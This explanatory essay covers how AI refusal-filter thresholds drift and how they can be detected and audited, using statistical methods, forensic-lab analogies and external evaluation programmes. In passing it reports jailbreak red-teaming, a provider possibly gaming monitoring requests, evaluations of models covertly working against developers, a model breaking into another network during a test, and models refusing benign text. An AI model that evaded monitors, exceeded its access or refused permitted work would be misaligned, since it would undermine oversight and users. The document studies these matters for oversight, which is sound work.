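| The cutoff | The classifier and the written rules | An engineer raises it during an outage and forgets to lower it again |
| The classifier | The cutoff | Retraining moves most scores up a little |
| The model behind the filter | The classifier and its cutoff | A probe reads the model's internal numbers, which mean something different after an update |
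| The traffic | Everything the developer controls | A new product brings in thousands of chemistry students |
| The written policy | The cutoff | "Detailed instructions" becomes "instructions" in the rules that a reasoning model applies |
| A capability test | The wording of the capability threshold | A developer retires one test, and its replacement is harder to trip |
| Human reviewers | Their instructions | Reviewers begin to call milder requests harmful |

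Some of these changes are deliberate, such as Anthropic's August 2026 biology update. But a deliberate change can still cause drift if nobody measures how it affects what the filter blocks.

New traffic is a special case, because the filter treats any given request exactly as before and only its overall rates change.

### The same cutoff on a retrained classifier

Suppose a filter blocks any request that scores above 0. Harmless requests score −2.6 on average and harmful ones 1.6, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The filter blocks 0.5% of harmless requests and misses 5.5% of harmful ones.

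The developer then retrains the classifier, and every score rises by 0.3. The cutoff is still 0, but the filter now blocks 1.1% of harmless requests and misses 2.9% of harmful ones. The classifier is no better or worse at telling the two groups apart, so the retraining had the same effect as lowering the old cutoff to −0.3. To keep the old error rates, the developer would have had to raise the cutoff to 0.3.

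Scores from real classifiers also change over time. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, cites a 2023 study of Perspective API, a service that scores how toxic a piece of text is. The scores varied enough between evaluation periods to change how language models ranked against each other. A website that hid every comment above a fixed score could have become stricter or looser without changing its settings.

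### Frozen test sets

A developer can check for drift by running the filter on a frozen test set, saving every score and decision, and repeating this after each change and on a regular schedule. Because the prompts stay the same, a difference in the results can't come from new traffic. If the filter flags more live requests but no more of the frozen set, users are probably sending different requests. If it flags more of both, the filter has probably become stricter.

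When a filter always gives the same text the same score, even one changed decision on the frozen set shows that something in the system has changed. Suppose the old version flagged 10 of 2,000 harmless prompts, and the retrained version flags the same 10 and another 10. If retraining had only reshuffled borderline decisions, each changed decision would have been equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all ten becoming stricter would be 1 in 1,024.

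Results are noisier if the filter reads answers that a model generates with some randomness, or if the developer draws new prompts for each run. The developer then needs to know how much variation is normal.

### Control charts and the size of the test set

A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, plots the result of each run against limits set in advance. The limits are usually three standard deviations ("three sigma") above and below the normal average. With n prompts and a normal flag rate of p, the expected number of flags is np, and the standard deviation is

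√(np(1 − p)).

With 2,000 harmless prompts and a normal flag rate of 0.5%, the expected number of flags is 10, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. The upper limit is 19.5, so the alarm sounds at 20 flags. An unchanged filter would reach 20 in about one run in 300, so a developer who runs the test daily would get a false alarm roughly every ten months.

Suppose the flag rate doubles to 1%. The count then averages 20, which is the alarm level, so a single run detects the doubling only about half the time. Many refusal filters have much lower flag rates. The final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested at Anthropic refused about 0.05% of traffic. At that rate, the same 2,000 prompts produce one flag on average. To keep false alarms about as rare as before, the alarm has to be set at 5 flags, which a doubled rate would almost never reach.

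| Harmless prompts | Normal flag rate | Expected flags | Alarm at | Chance that one run catches a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.5% | 10 | 20 | 53% |
| 6,000 | 0.5% | 30 | 47 | 96% |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 1 | 5 | 5% |
| 20,000 | 0.05% | 10 | 20 | 53% |
| 60,000 | 0.05% | 30 | 47 | 96% |

For detecting drift, the expected number of flags matters more than the number of prompts. A developer who expects 30 flags will nearly always notice if the flag rate doubles, but a filter with few false alarms needs a very large test set to produce that many flags.

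Repeated runs on new prompts also help. If the rate doubles from 0.5% to 1% and the developer draws 2,000 new prompts every day, the chance of at least one alarm within a week is over 99%. Rerunning the same 2,000 prompts adds nothing if the filter gives the same answers each time.

A control chart is much worse at showing that a filter has become looser than that it has become stricter. If a filter averages 10 flags per run, three standard deviations below that average is 0.5, so only a run with no flags would trigger an alarm. If the flag rate fell by half, fewer than 1% of runs would have no flags.

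A drift alarm has its own threshold and can make the same two kinds of error as the filter it monitors, false alarms and misses. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats detection as a hypothesis test of whether the model has changed, and looks for a test that minimises the sum of the two error rates. A developer may prefer to weight the two errors differently, because investigating a false alarm might take an engineer an afternoon, while a missed change to a biology filter could last for months.

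### The cumulative-sum test

A control chart considers each run separately, so it ignores the evidence in a series of slightly high counts. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test adds that evidence up. The sum starts at zero, and after each run it becomes

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + (x_t − μ) / σ − k).

Here x_t is the number of flags in run t, μ is the normal average and σ is the standard deviation. The constant k allows for ordinary variation and pulls the sum back towards zero when nothing has changed. The alarm sounds when the sum exceeds a limit, h. JMP's *One-Sided Cusum Charts*, from a statistics software manual, sets k by default to half the shift that the user wants to detect, so k is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation. A common choice for h is 5.

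With 10 expected flags and a standard deviation of 3.2, this means subtracting 11.6 from each count, adding up the results, and raising an alarm when the total exceeds 16. In this invented example, the true flag rate rises from 0.5% to 0.75% at the third run.

| Run | Flags | Flags minus 11.6 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −2.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 16 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
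| 5 | 13 | 1.4 | 8.2 |
| 6 | 17 | 5.4 | 13.6 |
| 7 | 15 | 3.4 | 17.0 (alarm) |

No single run reached 20 flags, so the control chart would not have signaled a change. On average, the CUSUM test detects an increase of this size in about five runs, and the control chart in about eight. The last run where the CUSUM total was zero also shows roughly when the change began, which helps an engineer work out which update caused it.

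A second sum can track counts that are too low, using μ − x_t in place of x_t − μ. If the flag rate fell by half, this sum would signal a drift after about five runs, whereas the control chart would probably take more than a hundred. *INSY 7330-6*, a set of Auburn University lecture notes, describes detecting gradual shifts as the main use of CUSUM charts. The method is well established in manufacturing, and the international standard for it, ISO's *Control charts* (2021), covers counts as well as measurements.

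### Comparing scores and comparing versions

Counting flags uses little of the data, since for 1,990 of the 2,000 prompts it records only that they scored below the cutoff. A developer who has the scores can compare all of them. For each score, the developer calculates the share of prompts at or below it before and after the change, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. With two separate samples of 2,000 prompts, chance alone produces a gap of more than 4.3 percentage points only about one time in 20. In the retraining example, the gap would be about 12 points, so this test would almost certainly detect the change.

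A gap in the scores doesn't always mean that the threshold has moved, because retraining might stretch the scale without changing any decision. But a change that affects only advanced chemistry questions could double refusals in that subject and barely alter the overall distribution. The developer should therefore also compare scores near the cutoff, and compare important groups of users separately.

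The most direct method is to run the old and new versions on the same traffic while enforcing only one version's decisions. Suppose each version would block 5,000 of a million requests, but they agree on only 4,000 of those. The new version would then let through 1,000 requests that the old one blocks, and block 1,000 that the old one lets through. Reviewers read these 2,000 requests and find 30 harmful ones in the first group and 10 in the second. The new version therefore misses 20 more harmful requests than the old one, a difference that doesn't show up in the flag rates because they are identical.

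Comparing each version only with the one before it can hide slow drift. If each of ten releases raises the false positive rate by 7%, the rate nearly doubles, although no single comparison looks alarming. Comparing every release with the same old version would reveal this.

### Why missed requests are harder to track

False alarms are easier to detect than misses, because users complain about them and reviewers can read the requests that a filter blocked, whereas a successful attacker doesn't report the miss. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million requests a day, the filter misses five dangerous requests daily. Reviewers who read 10,000 randomly chosen requests that got through would have about a 0.5% chance of finding one. They would do better by reading requests that scored just below the cutoff, but would still overlook any attack that the classifier scored as clearly harmless.

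With a frozen set of harmful prompts, the developer doesn't have to search for them, and the arithmetic is the same as for false alarms. If the filter normally misses 5% of 200 harmful prompts, the developer expects 10 misses and has about an even chance of catching a doubling of the miss rate. If it normally misses 1%, the developer needs 3,000 harmful prompts for a 96% chance of catching a doubling. A developer can collect thousands of harmless prompts from ordinary use, but experts have to write or check the harmful ones, and the collection may be dangerous to keep.

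Running two versions of a classifier side by side also lets reviewers compare their misses without knowing how many harmful requests the traffic contains, but it doesn't reveal attacks that get past both versions.

### How rarity shifts human judgment

The thresholds of people who label requests or check a filter's decisions can drift even if their instructions stay the same. One cause is that what they are looking for becomes more or less common. Experiments have found that this change can move people's thresholds in either direction.

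Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the images in that work showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 images in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. The false alarm rate was 20% in normal work and 27% in the laboratory, but that difference could be due to chance. The radiologists knew the second session was a study, which may also have affected the results.

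In fingerprint work, matching pairs are probably more common than non-matching ones, so prints from innocent suspects are the rare case. Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022), in *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees*, asked forensic science trainees and untrained people to compare 100 pairs of prints. When half the pairs came from different people, participants wrongly called 45% of those pairs a match. When only a tenth did, they wrongly called 70% of them a match. Participants could still tell the pairs apart equally well, but they needed less similarity to declare a match, and training did not prevent this shift. Professional examiners make far fewer false matches, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

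Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found the opposite effect. They showed people 800 computer-generated faces and asked whether each person was a threat. After the first 200, they made threatening faces rarer for some participants, who then began to call fairly neutral faces threatening. Participants also began to call more proposals unethical when unethical research proposals became rarer, and more dots blue when blue dots did. In one dot experiment, the researchers told some participants to be consistent and offered some of them money for it, but their judgments still shifted.

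Feedback may explain the difference. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people who were told after each answer whether they were right became reluctant to report a rare target. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead stretched the category to include milder cases. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that feedback plays this role when people don't already know how rare the target is. Radiologists know that cancer is rare, which may be why they missed more of it in normal work.

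None of these experiments tested people who review AI requests. But if harmful requests become rare in the reviewers' queue, and nobody tells the reviewers whether their answers are right, they might begin to label borderline requests as harmful. A classifier trained on those labels would become stricter, even though nobody had changed the policy or the cutoff. A developer could check for this by giving reviewers some old requests again and comparing the new labels with the old ones, much as Ulery and colleagues retested fingerprint examiners after seven months.

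### Blind cases at the Houston laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center, the city's independent crime laboratory, began running unannounced mock cases in 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a quality team separate from the examiners invents names and case details and submits the evidence through the police property room. Police officers let the team use their names, so each request seems to come from a real officer. By 2018 the laboratory was aiming for mock cases equal to 5% of its casework.

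Examiners completed 901 mock cases by the end of 2018, all satisfactorily, and recognised 51 of them as mock. Some had handwriting too neat to pass for a police officer's, so the quality team began writing with their non-dominant hands. The laboratory gave a gift card to anyone who spotted a mock case, and used the clues that gave the cases away to improve the next ones.

The firearms results are more detailed. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report 51 cases up to June 2021:

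| Comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases | Number | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 386 | 267 | 119 (31%) | 0 |
| Different guns | 143 | 37 | 106 (74%) | 0 |

The absence of wrong answers is encouraging, but each result was the agreed opinion of two examiners, and 143 comparisons are too few to rule out a false match rate of 2%. The programme is also too small to detect drift in rare errors. The laboratory made about 26 different-gun comparisons a year, so even if the false match rate rose to 5%, it would have about a one in four chance of seeing no false matches in a year. Inconclusive answers are common enough to chart, but the laboratory deliberately submits difficult evidence, so their rate could change because the mock cases had become harder. In the early years, the laboratory also kept inconsistent records of which guns it had used and which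 items it expected to be inconclusive.

The fingerprint tests revealed a problem with the computer search that gives examiners a list of candidates. CSAFE reports that examiners made no false identifications among 376 prints but found no match for 41% of them, although the true source was in the database. When the list included the right person, examiners wrongly rejected that person only twice. But the right person was in the top ten only 41.7% of the time, compared with the 53.4% expected from the quality of the prints. A test that only asked examiners to compare pairs of prints would not have revealed this problem.

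Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like this needs at least two full-time staff, though most laboratory sections spent little on supplies. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* concludes that Houston ran its programme without a substantial budget increase, but that small laboratories without a quality team would find this harder.

An AI developer could slip test requests with known answers into its reviewers' queue in the same way, but would need to keep the harmful ones rare. If one request in 1,000 is normally harmful, adding one harmful test request for every 20 real requests would make harmful requests about 50 times as common, which could change how the reviewers judge them. Test requests may also measure errors without preventing them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not improve cancer detection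 beyond what screening every image twice achieved.

### Tracking deployed models from outside

Outsiders usually can't see a filter's scores or cutoff, but they can send the same prompts repeatedly and record the responses. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) did this in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. Every two weeks, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and a DeepSeek model to repeat each of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues, and counted the refusals. They chose Wikipedia because neutral encyclopedia text should seldom need blocking.

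They found several changes that the companies hadn't announced. GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% in the second half of August 2025. In early September, GPT-5's refusals in the abortion category rose from zero to 20%. These examples come from only two pages, and a tracker that follows hundreds of topics will record some jumps by chance.

The researchers therefore sent a few of the pages to GPT-4.1, whose abortion refusals had also risen, another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated control page. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular runs. If the chance of refusal had been 75% all along, three runs in a row without a refusal would have happened less than 2% of the time. A real change therefore seems likely, but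 the researchers had no repeated runs from before the increase to compare with.

Overall refusal rates can also mislead. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 only 1.2%, which fits OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses less. But 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, compared with 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the rates are about 1.2% and 1.1%, so most of the apparent difference may have little to do with sensitive content. The stated reason may not be the real one, though, since GPT-4.1 repeated many pages longer than some it refused as too long. The counts also leave out answers that avoid the request without openly refusing, such as a DeepSeek answer that replaced a text on Taiwan with the Chinese government's position.

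*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method that detects changes in the model but doesn't measure refusals. The researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months, and asked for one token in reply along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate a little even if the model stays the same, so the researchers compared the averages from each 24 requests with those from the next 24. They reported a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above that service's usual level.

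They found 37 suspected changes, or nearly one per service per year, and 34 of them affected models whose weights are public. Two of the providers they contacted didn't reply. Two others declined to give details, though one of these said it changes its models regularly. Without confirmation, nobody can say how many of the 37 were changes to a model and how many came from new hardware or software.

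The cheap method could be used to decide when to run the expensive one. At GPT-4.1's prices, sending "x" every hour cost 14 cents a year, while one round of Dai and colleagues' test on GPT-5 cost $150 to $210. But the cheap method needs the probabilities, which only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through one large gateway supplied. A company can also move the cutoff of a separate refusal filter without changing the model, which would leave the probabilities unchanged. Refusal tests therefore still have to run on a regular schedule. Neither study tested dangerous biology or cybersecurity requests, for which drift would matter most.

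### How test sets wear out

A frozen test set becomes less useful if its prompts leak into training data, because the classifier can learn to handle those prompts well while getting worse at similar ones. A developer can check for this by writing new prompts of the same kind and comparing error rates on the two sets. An outside tester also has to consider deliberate evasion. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider could recognise monitoring requests and keep its answers consistent only for those, though it would risk its reputation if caught.

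Test sets also become outdated. Dai and colleagues fixed each Wikipedia page at one version, and the GPT models sometimes refused with the explanation that a page described events after their training data ended. A later model that knows about those events might repeat the page, which would lower the refusal rate without any change in policy. The method of counting refusals becomes outdated too. The researchers needed an almost entirely new list of refusal phrases when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1. Collections of attacks probably become outdated even faster, since attackers abandon methods that no longer work.

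Developers can make a test set less reliable by using it to choose between versions of a classifier. Suppose they train 20 classifiers that all truly miss 5% of harmful requests, and test each on the same 200 harmful prompts. Each will miss about 10 on average, but the best will typically miss only about five. If the developer releases that one and reports a 2.5% miss rate, the apparent improvement is due to chance. The next test on new prompts will probably show a rate near 5%, which could look like drift even though nothing has changed.

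A developer can reduce all of these problems by keeping one part of the test set fixed and replacing another part every few months. Running the old and new prompts side by side for a while keeps the results comparable. The developer should also hide some prompts from the people who train and tune the filter. Houston separates these roles by having its quality team, not the examiners, prepare the mock cases and hold the answers.

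## Who checks from outside

Houston's quality team is separate from the examiners it tests, but it works for the same laboratory. An AI developer that hides test prompts from its own engineers has a similar arrangement, and outsiders have to trust the company's account of the results. England and Wales have spent almost twenty years building an outside check on forensic laboratories, while outside checks on AI filters are much newer. So far these have mostly measured how well a filter works at its current threshold, and have rarely assessed whether that threshold is right.

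### The Forensic Science Regulator

The Home Office created the post of Forensic Science Regulator in 2007 to set quality standards for forensic work in England and Wales. At first the regulator could publish standards but not enforce them. The Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 gave the post legal powers, and a statutory code of practice took effect in October 2023. A court may now consider a laboratory's failure to follow the code. If the regulator believes that someone's work creates a substantial risk to an investigation or the course of justice, the regulator can investigate and order that work to stop.

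Most routine inspection happens through accreditation. Assessors from UKAS, the national accreditation body, examine a laboratory's written methods, the experiments behind them and its training records. They also watch staff at work and review the laboratory's results in proficiency tests, in which staff analyse samples with known answers.

An assessor can therefore ask whether a laboratory has a documented rule and some evidence for it. But the code sets no minimum number of matching points for fingerprints, so examiners at two accredited bureaux can require different amounts of agreement. Proficiency tests are also usually too small to measure rare errors. An examiner who wrongly matches 1% of pairs of prints from different people has a 90% chance of making no such mistake in a test with ten of these pairs.

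Accreditation did not prevent several well-known failures. In 2017 British police began reviewing more than 10,000 cases after evidence emerged that staff at Randox Testing Services, an accredited toxicology laboratory in Manchester, had manipulated data. The Washington, DC, laboratory that concealed a firearms error was also accredited. Its accrediting body suspended the accreditation in 2021, after outside experts working for prosecutors reported the problem.

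The closest parallel to a badly set AI cutoff is the stochastic threshold used by the Austin DNA laboratory. Texas already required crime laboratories to be accredited when a state commission found that Austin lacked the data to support its threshold. The commission examined whether the experiments justified the number, and an auditor of AI thresholds would need to do the same.

Accreditation is better at getting a laboratory to write down its procedures than at catching a bad threshold or a dishonest employee. It led at least one English fingerprint bureau to improve its notes. Its known failures don't show that it is useless, because nobody can count the failures it prevented.

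### The Scottish review of 2026

Scotland is outside the regulator's remit. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner reviewed the country's fingerprint service in the *Joint Assurance Review of the Acquisition, Retention, Use and Destruction of Fingerprints* (2026), which went to the Scottish Parliament in March. The commissioner praised the forensic service and noted that UKAS had accredited most of its laboratory techniques and its identification work.

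The most serious problems were in police custody. In a three-month sample, Police Scotland failed 3,202 times to fingerprint people it had arrested and formally accused, and in 144 of those cases the person had no prints on file. The forensic service returned 24% of the forms it received from custody staff, for reasons such as missing or inaccurate information. But none of the review's ten recommendations concerns how much agreement an examiner should need before declaring a match.

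The commissioner carried out the review in partnership with the police inspectorate, Police Scotland and the forensic service itself. This probably made it easier to get information, but it also made the review less independent.

The 2011 inquiry had recommended blind examination of prints, but the review found that Scottish disclosure rules give defence experts too much access to the case for them to work blind. Nobody independently verifies the defence expert's conclusion either. The commissioner made no recommendation on this and only encouraged the forensic service to discuss it with prosecutors. An auditor who reads a developer's reasons for a cutoff before judging any requests could likewise be influenced by those reasons.

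### Attacks on a finished filter

Testers with the least access to AI safeguards see only what a user sees. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* describes several such tests of Claude Fable 5's safeguards. A private bounty programme drew 2,000 submissions and no jailbreaks. The firm 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying to create ransomware and failed. Trajectory Labs exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser after five days of repeated attempts.

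Both firms tested Fable's safeguards on the older Opus 4.8 model, so an attack may have failed because the model was too weak rather than because the filter stopped it. The testers took the cutoff as given and tried to get past it.

Anthropic reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found both the old and new safeguards on Fable 5 extraordinarily strong, meaning hard to get past. But a filter that blocked every request would be even stronger, so whether the new classifier was worthwhile also depended on how many extra false alarms it raised. Nothing Anthropic reported suggests that CAISI weighed those false alarms against the added protection from attacks.

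Anthropic has since promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It will also share any new safeguards it builds in response to serious jailbreaks, so that officials can test them. This covers a filter tightened after an attack, but not clearly one loosened after complaints, as the biology filter was in August.

Responsibility within the government is also divided. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, a June 2026 executive order asked companies to provide new models 30 days before general release. The order split testing among several security agencies, including the National Security Agency, and did not give CAISI the central role. Testing before release can't detect later changes to a threshold, and with several agencies involved, it is less clear which one should track them.

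### Testers who could see the scores

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has had deeper access. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given the institute and its American counterpart early versions of its safeguards, lists of known weaknesses and live classifier scores. OpenAI let the British institute read the reasoning of its safety monitors and switch off individual safeguards on test accounts.

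A tester who can see the classifier's scores, and not just which attacks got through, can tell whether the threshold is badly placed or the classifier can't recognise the danger. Suppose the threshold is 0.70 and two attacks succeed, one with a score of 0.68 and the other with 0.05. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 would stop the first attack. No reasonable threshold would stop the second, which needs a better classifier.

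The companies gave the institutes this access mainly to help them find better attacks. In December 2025 the British institute reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. For two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to find one in biology rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours. This is good evidence that safeguards improved, but not that either developer had chosen the right balance between misses and false alarms.

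SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra came closer to reviewing OpenAI's choice of threshold, because it measured how often the system refused benign requests as well as harmful ones. Anyone who sees both figures can argue that Astra is too strict or too lenient. But SecureBio measured only one setting per model. To review OpenAI's choice, it would have needed results at several other settings and OpenAI's reasons for rejecting those settings.

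Irregular's cybersecurity tests of Astra provided evidence about a capability threshold, not a filter's cutoff. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes such independent work as open-ended, with outside teams using their own methods to test a particular capability. Irregular could report how many challenges Astra solved, but OpenAI had already defined Critical and decided for itself whether the evidence met that definition.

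Outsiders have occasionally advised AI companies on where to set limits. OpenAI surveyed 14 experts before setting some of its biology thresholds, and Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the rewritten rules for Fable 5's biology filter. But the companies chose whom to ask, and the public can't tell how far they followed the advice.

### The embedded assessments at OpenAI

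Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before release comes too late. Some dangers arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally, and many depend on the company's procedures. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, wants outside evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees.

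OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September 2026. On 16 November the company announced its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Announced scale |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
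| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Not stated |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a test of its monitors planned later | One training run at first |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December |

None of these assignments covers the cutoff of a refusal filter or the definition of a capability threshold. METR's planned test of monitors comes closest, because a monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of whether OpenAI's tests are good enough, which at least examines a choice the company made. But those tests concern deception and similar behaviour, not which user requests to block.

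Access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested, and Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff can read internal test results, the models' raw reasoning and safety case documents. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that no standards for such work exist yet. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts the team without OpenAI's approval. EconoTimes'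 *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had said by 4 December that the limits on its access might prevent it from answering its main questions.

Disputes stay within OpenAI. Transluce can take a disagreement to executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or directly to the committee. The committee is more independent than the staff under review, but no outside body can overrule it.

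OpenAI's protocols address conflicts of interest through disclosures and cooling-off periods. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. Goodfire's position is less clear. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the arrangement to contract work. It also cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

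All four assessors could be perfectly honest and still have reason to stay on good terms with a company that controls their future access.

The publication terms that Mowshowitz quotes let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the board committee will receive Transluce's complete report.

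### Audits in law and by pledge

Illinois passed the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and the annual audits start in 2028.

An annual audit that looked only at current settings would miss much of what changed during the year. Anthropic announced three changes to Fable 5's safeguards in the model's first two months. An auditor arriving a year later would need to examine each of them, including any the company had since reversed.

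The White House accord is faster but weaker. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no dates when six companies signed it in September. On 3 December they agreed to the deadlines listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

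| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a schedule for building technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put basic internal standards for the controls into effect, and try to have independent directors review whether it is keeping to the accord |

The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. As Stan points out, the auditors have no set finish date. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

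What the audits would cover is also uncertain. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That wording fits a model that breaks into another company's network during a test, as happened earlier in the year. It doesn't obviously cover a filter that refuses too few or too many biology requests.

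### What an auditor of thresholds would need

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. A threshold suits this approach well. A developer could claim, for example, that its biology filter misses at most 5% of harmful requests, and that it treats one miss as being as bad as 200 false alarms. To check both parts, an auditor would need four things:

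- **Score distributions.** The auditor should have the scores of harmful and harmless test requests, with separate results for important groups of users, so that it can work out the error rates at other cutoffs.
- **The change history.** This should cover the written rules, the classifier and the model behind it as well as the cutoff.
- **Samples of blocked and allowed traffic.** The auditor should draw them itself, because a company could choose flattering examples.
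- **Authority to run blind tests.** The auditor should be able to send test requests that the filter's operators can't recognise.

Samples from near the cutoff would let an auditor check the choice of threshold as well as the filter's performance. Let R be the number of false alarms that the company considers as bad as one miss. Under the expected-cost rule, a request exactly at the cutoff should have a probability of harm of

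p = 1 / (1 + R).

The auditor can estimate p and solve for R. Suppose experts read 2,000 requests that scored very close to the cutoff and judge 10 of them harmful. Then p is 0.5% and R is 199, so the company is acting as though a miss were 199 times as bad as a false alarm. Allowing for sampling error, the true R could be from about 110 to 420.

If the company had claimed a ratio of 200, its cutoff would be consistent with the claim. If it had claimed 5,000, the experts should have found fewer than one harmful request in the sample, so the filter would be much looser than the company's own policy implied. The auditor could report either result without deciding which ratio is right.

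The experts' own mistakes could distort this calculation. A reviewer who wrongly calls 0.5% of harmless requests harmful would also find 10 in 2,000. A second expert should therefore recheck every request that the first calls harmful, with other requests mixed in so that the second expert doesn't know which ones the first flagged. Both should finish before they see the company's reasons for the cutoff.

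To check the change history, the auditor could pick 20 dates at random and compare the log with the settings in force on those dates. If the log were wrong on 10% of days, the auditor would find at least one discrepancy 88% of the time.

Blind tests would show whether the filter works as well in ordinary use as in tests the company knows about. Suppose the filter misses 15 of 300 harmful prompts in the company's own test, and 30 of 300 similar prompts sent from ordinary accounts. Chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 50. The auditor would have to spread the prompts over many accounts, because a developer may apply a stricter threshold to an account that keeps sending suspicious requests. A few people at the company who don't run the filter would also need to know about the test, so that nobody reports the auditor to the police.

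### Who pays the auditor

An auditor has a reason to report good news if its client can replace it. The problem also exists outside AI, since forensic laboratories pay for their own accreditation.

The best evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that auditors whom the factories chose and paid often placed pollution readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the change in payment mattered by itself.

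A state could reproduce the whole arrangement by charging developers a fee and assigning the auditors itself. Transluce also avoids the direct conflict of interest by refusing payment, but a nonprofit can do only a limited amount of unpaid work for developers.

### Secrecy and privacy

Developers can use confidentiality to hide embarrassing evidence as well as to protect attack methods, and readers can't tell which they are doing.

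METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and had the right to disclose that the redactions mattered, so readers knew that important evidence was missing but couldn't judge it for themselves.

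An auditor of thresholds could publish answers to a fixed list of questions agreed before the audit, such as whether the change log was complete, whether the error rates matched the company's claims and whether the cutoff fitted its stated weighting. The permitted answers should include "could not determine". None of this would reveal the cutoff or a working attack. A government agency should receive the full report, because under the OpenAI pilot only the company's own board committee sees everything.

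OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay with a fixed limit is reasonable for a working jailbreak. There is much less reason to delay a finding that the filter blocks too many harmless requests.

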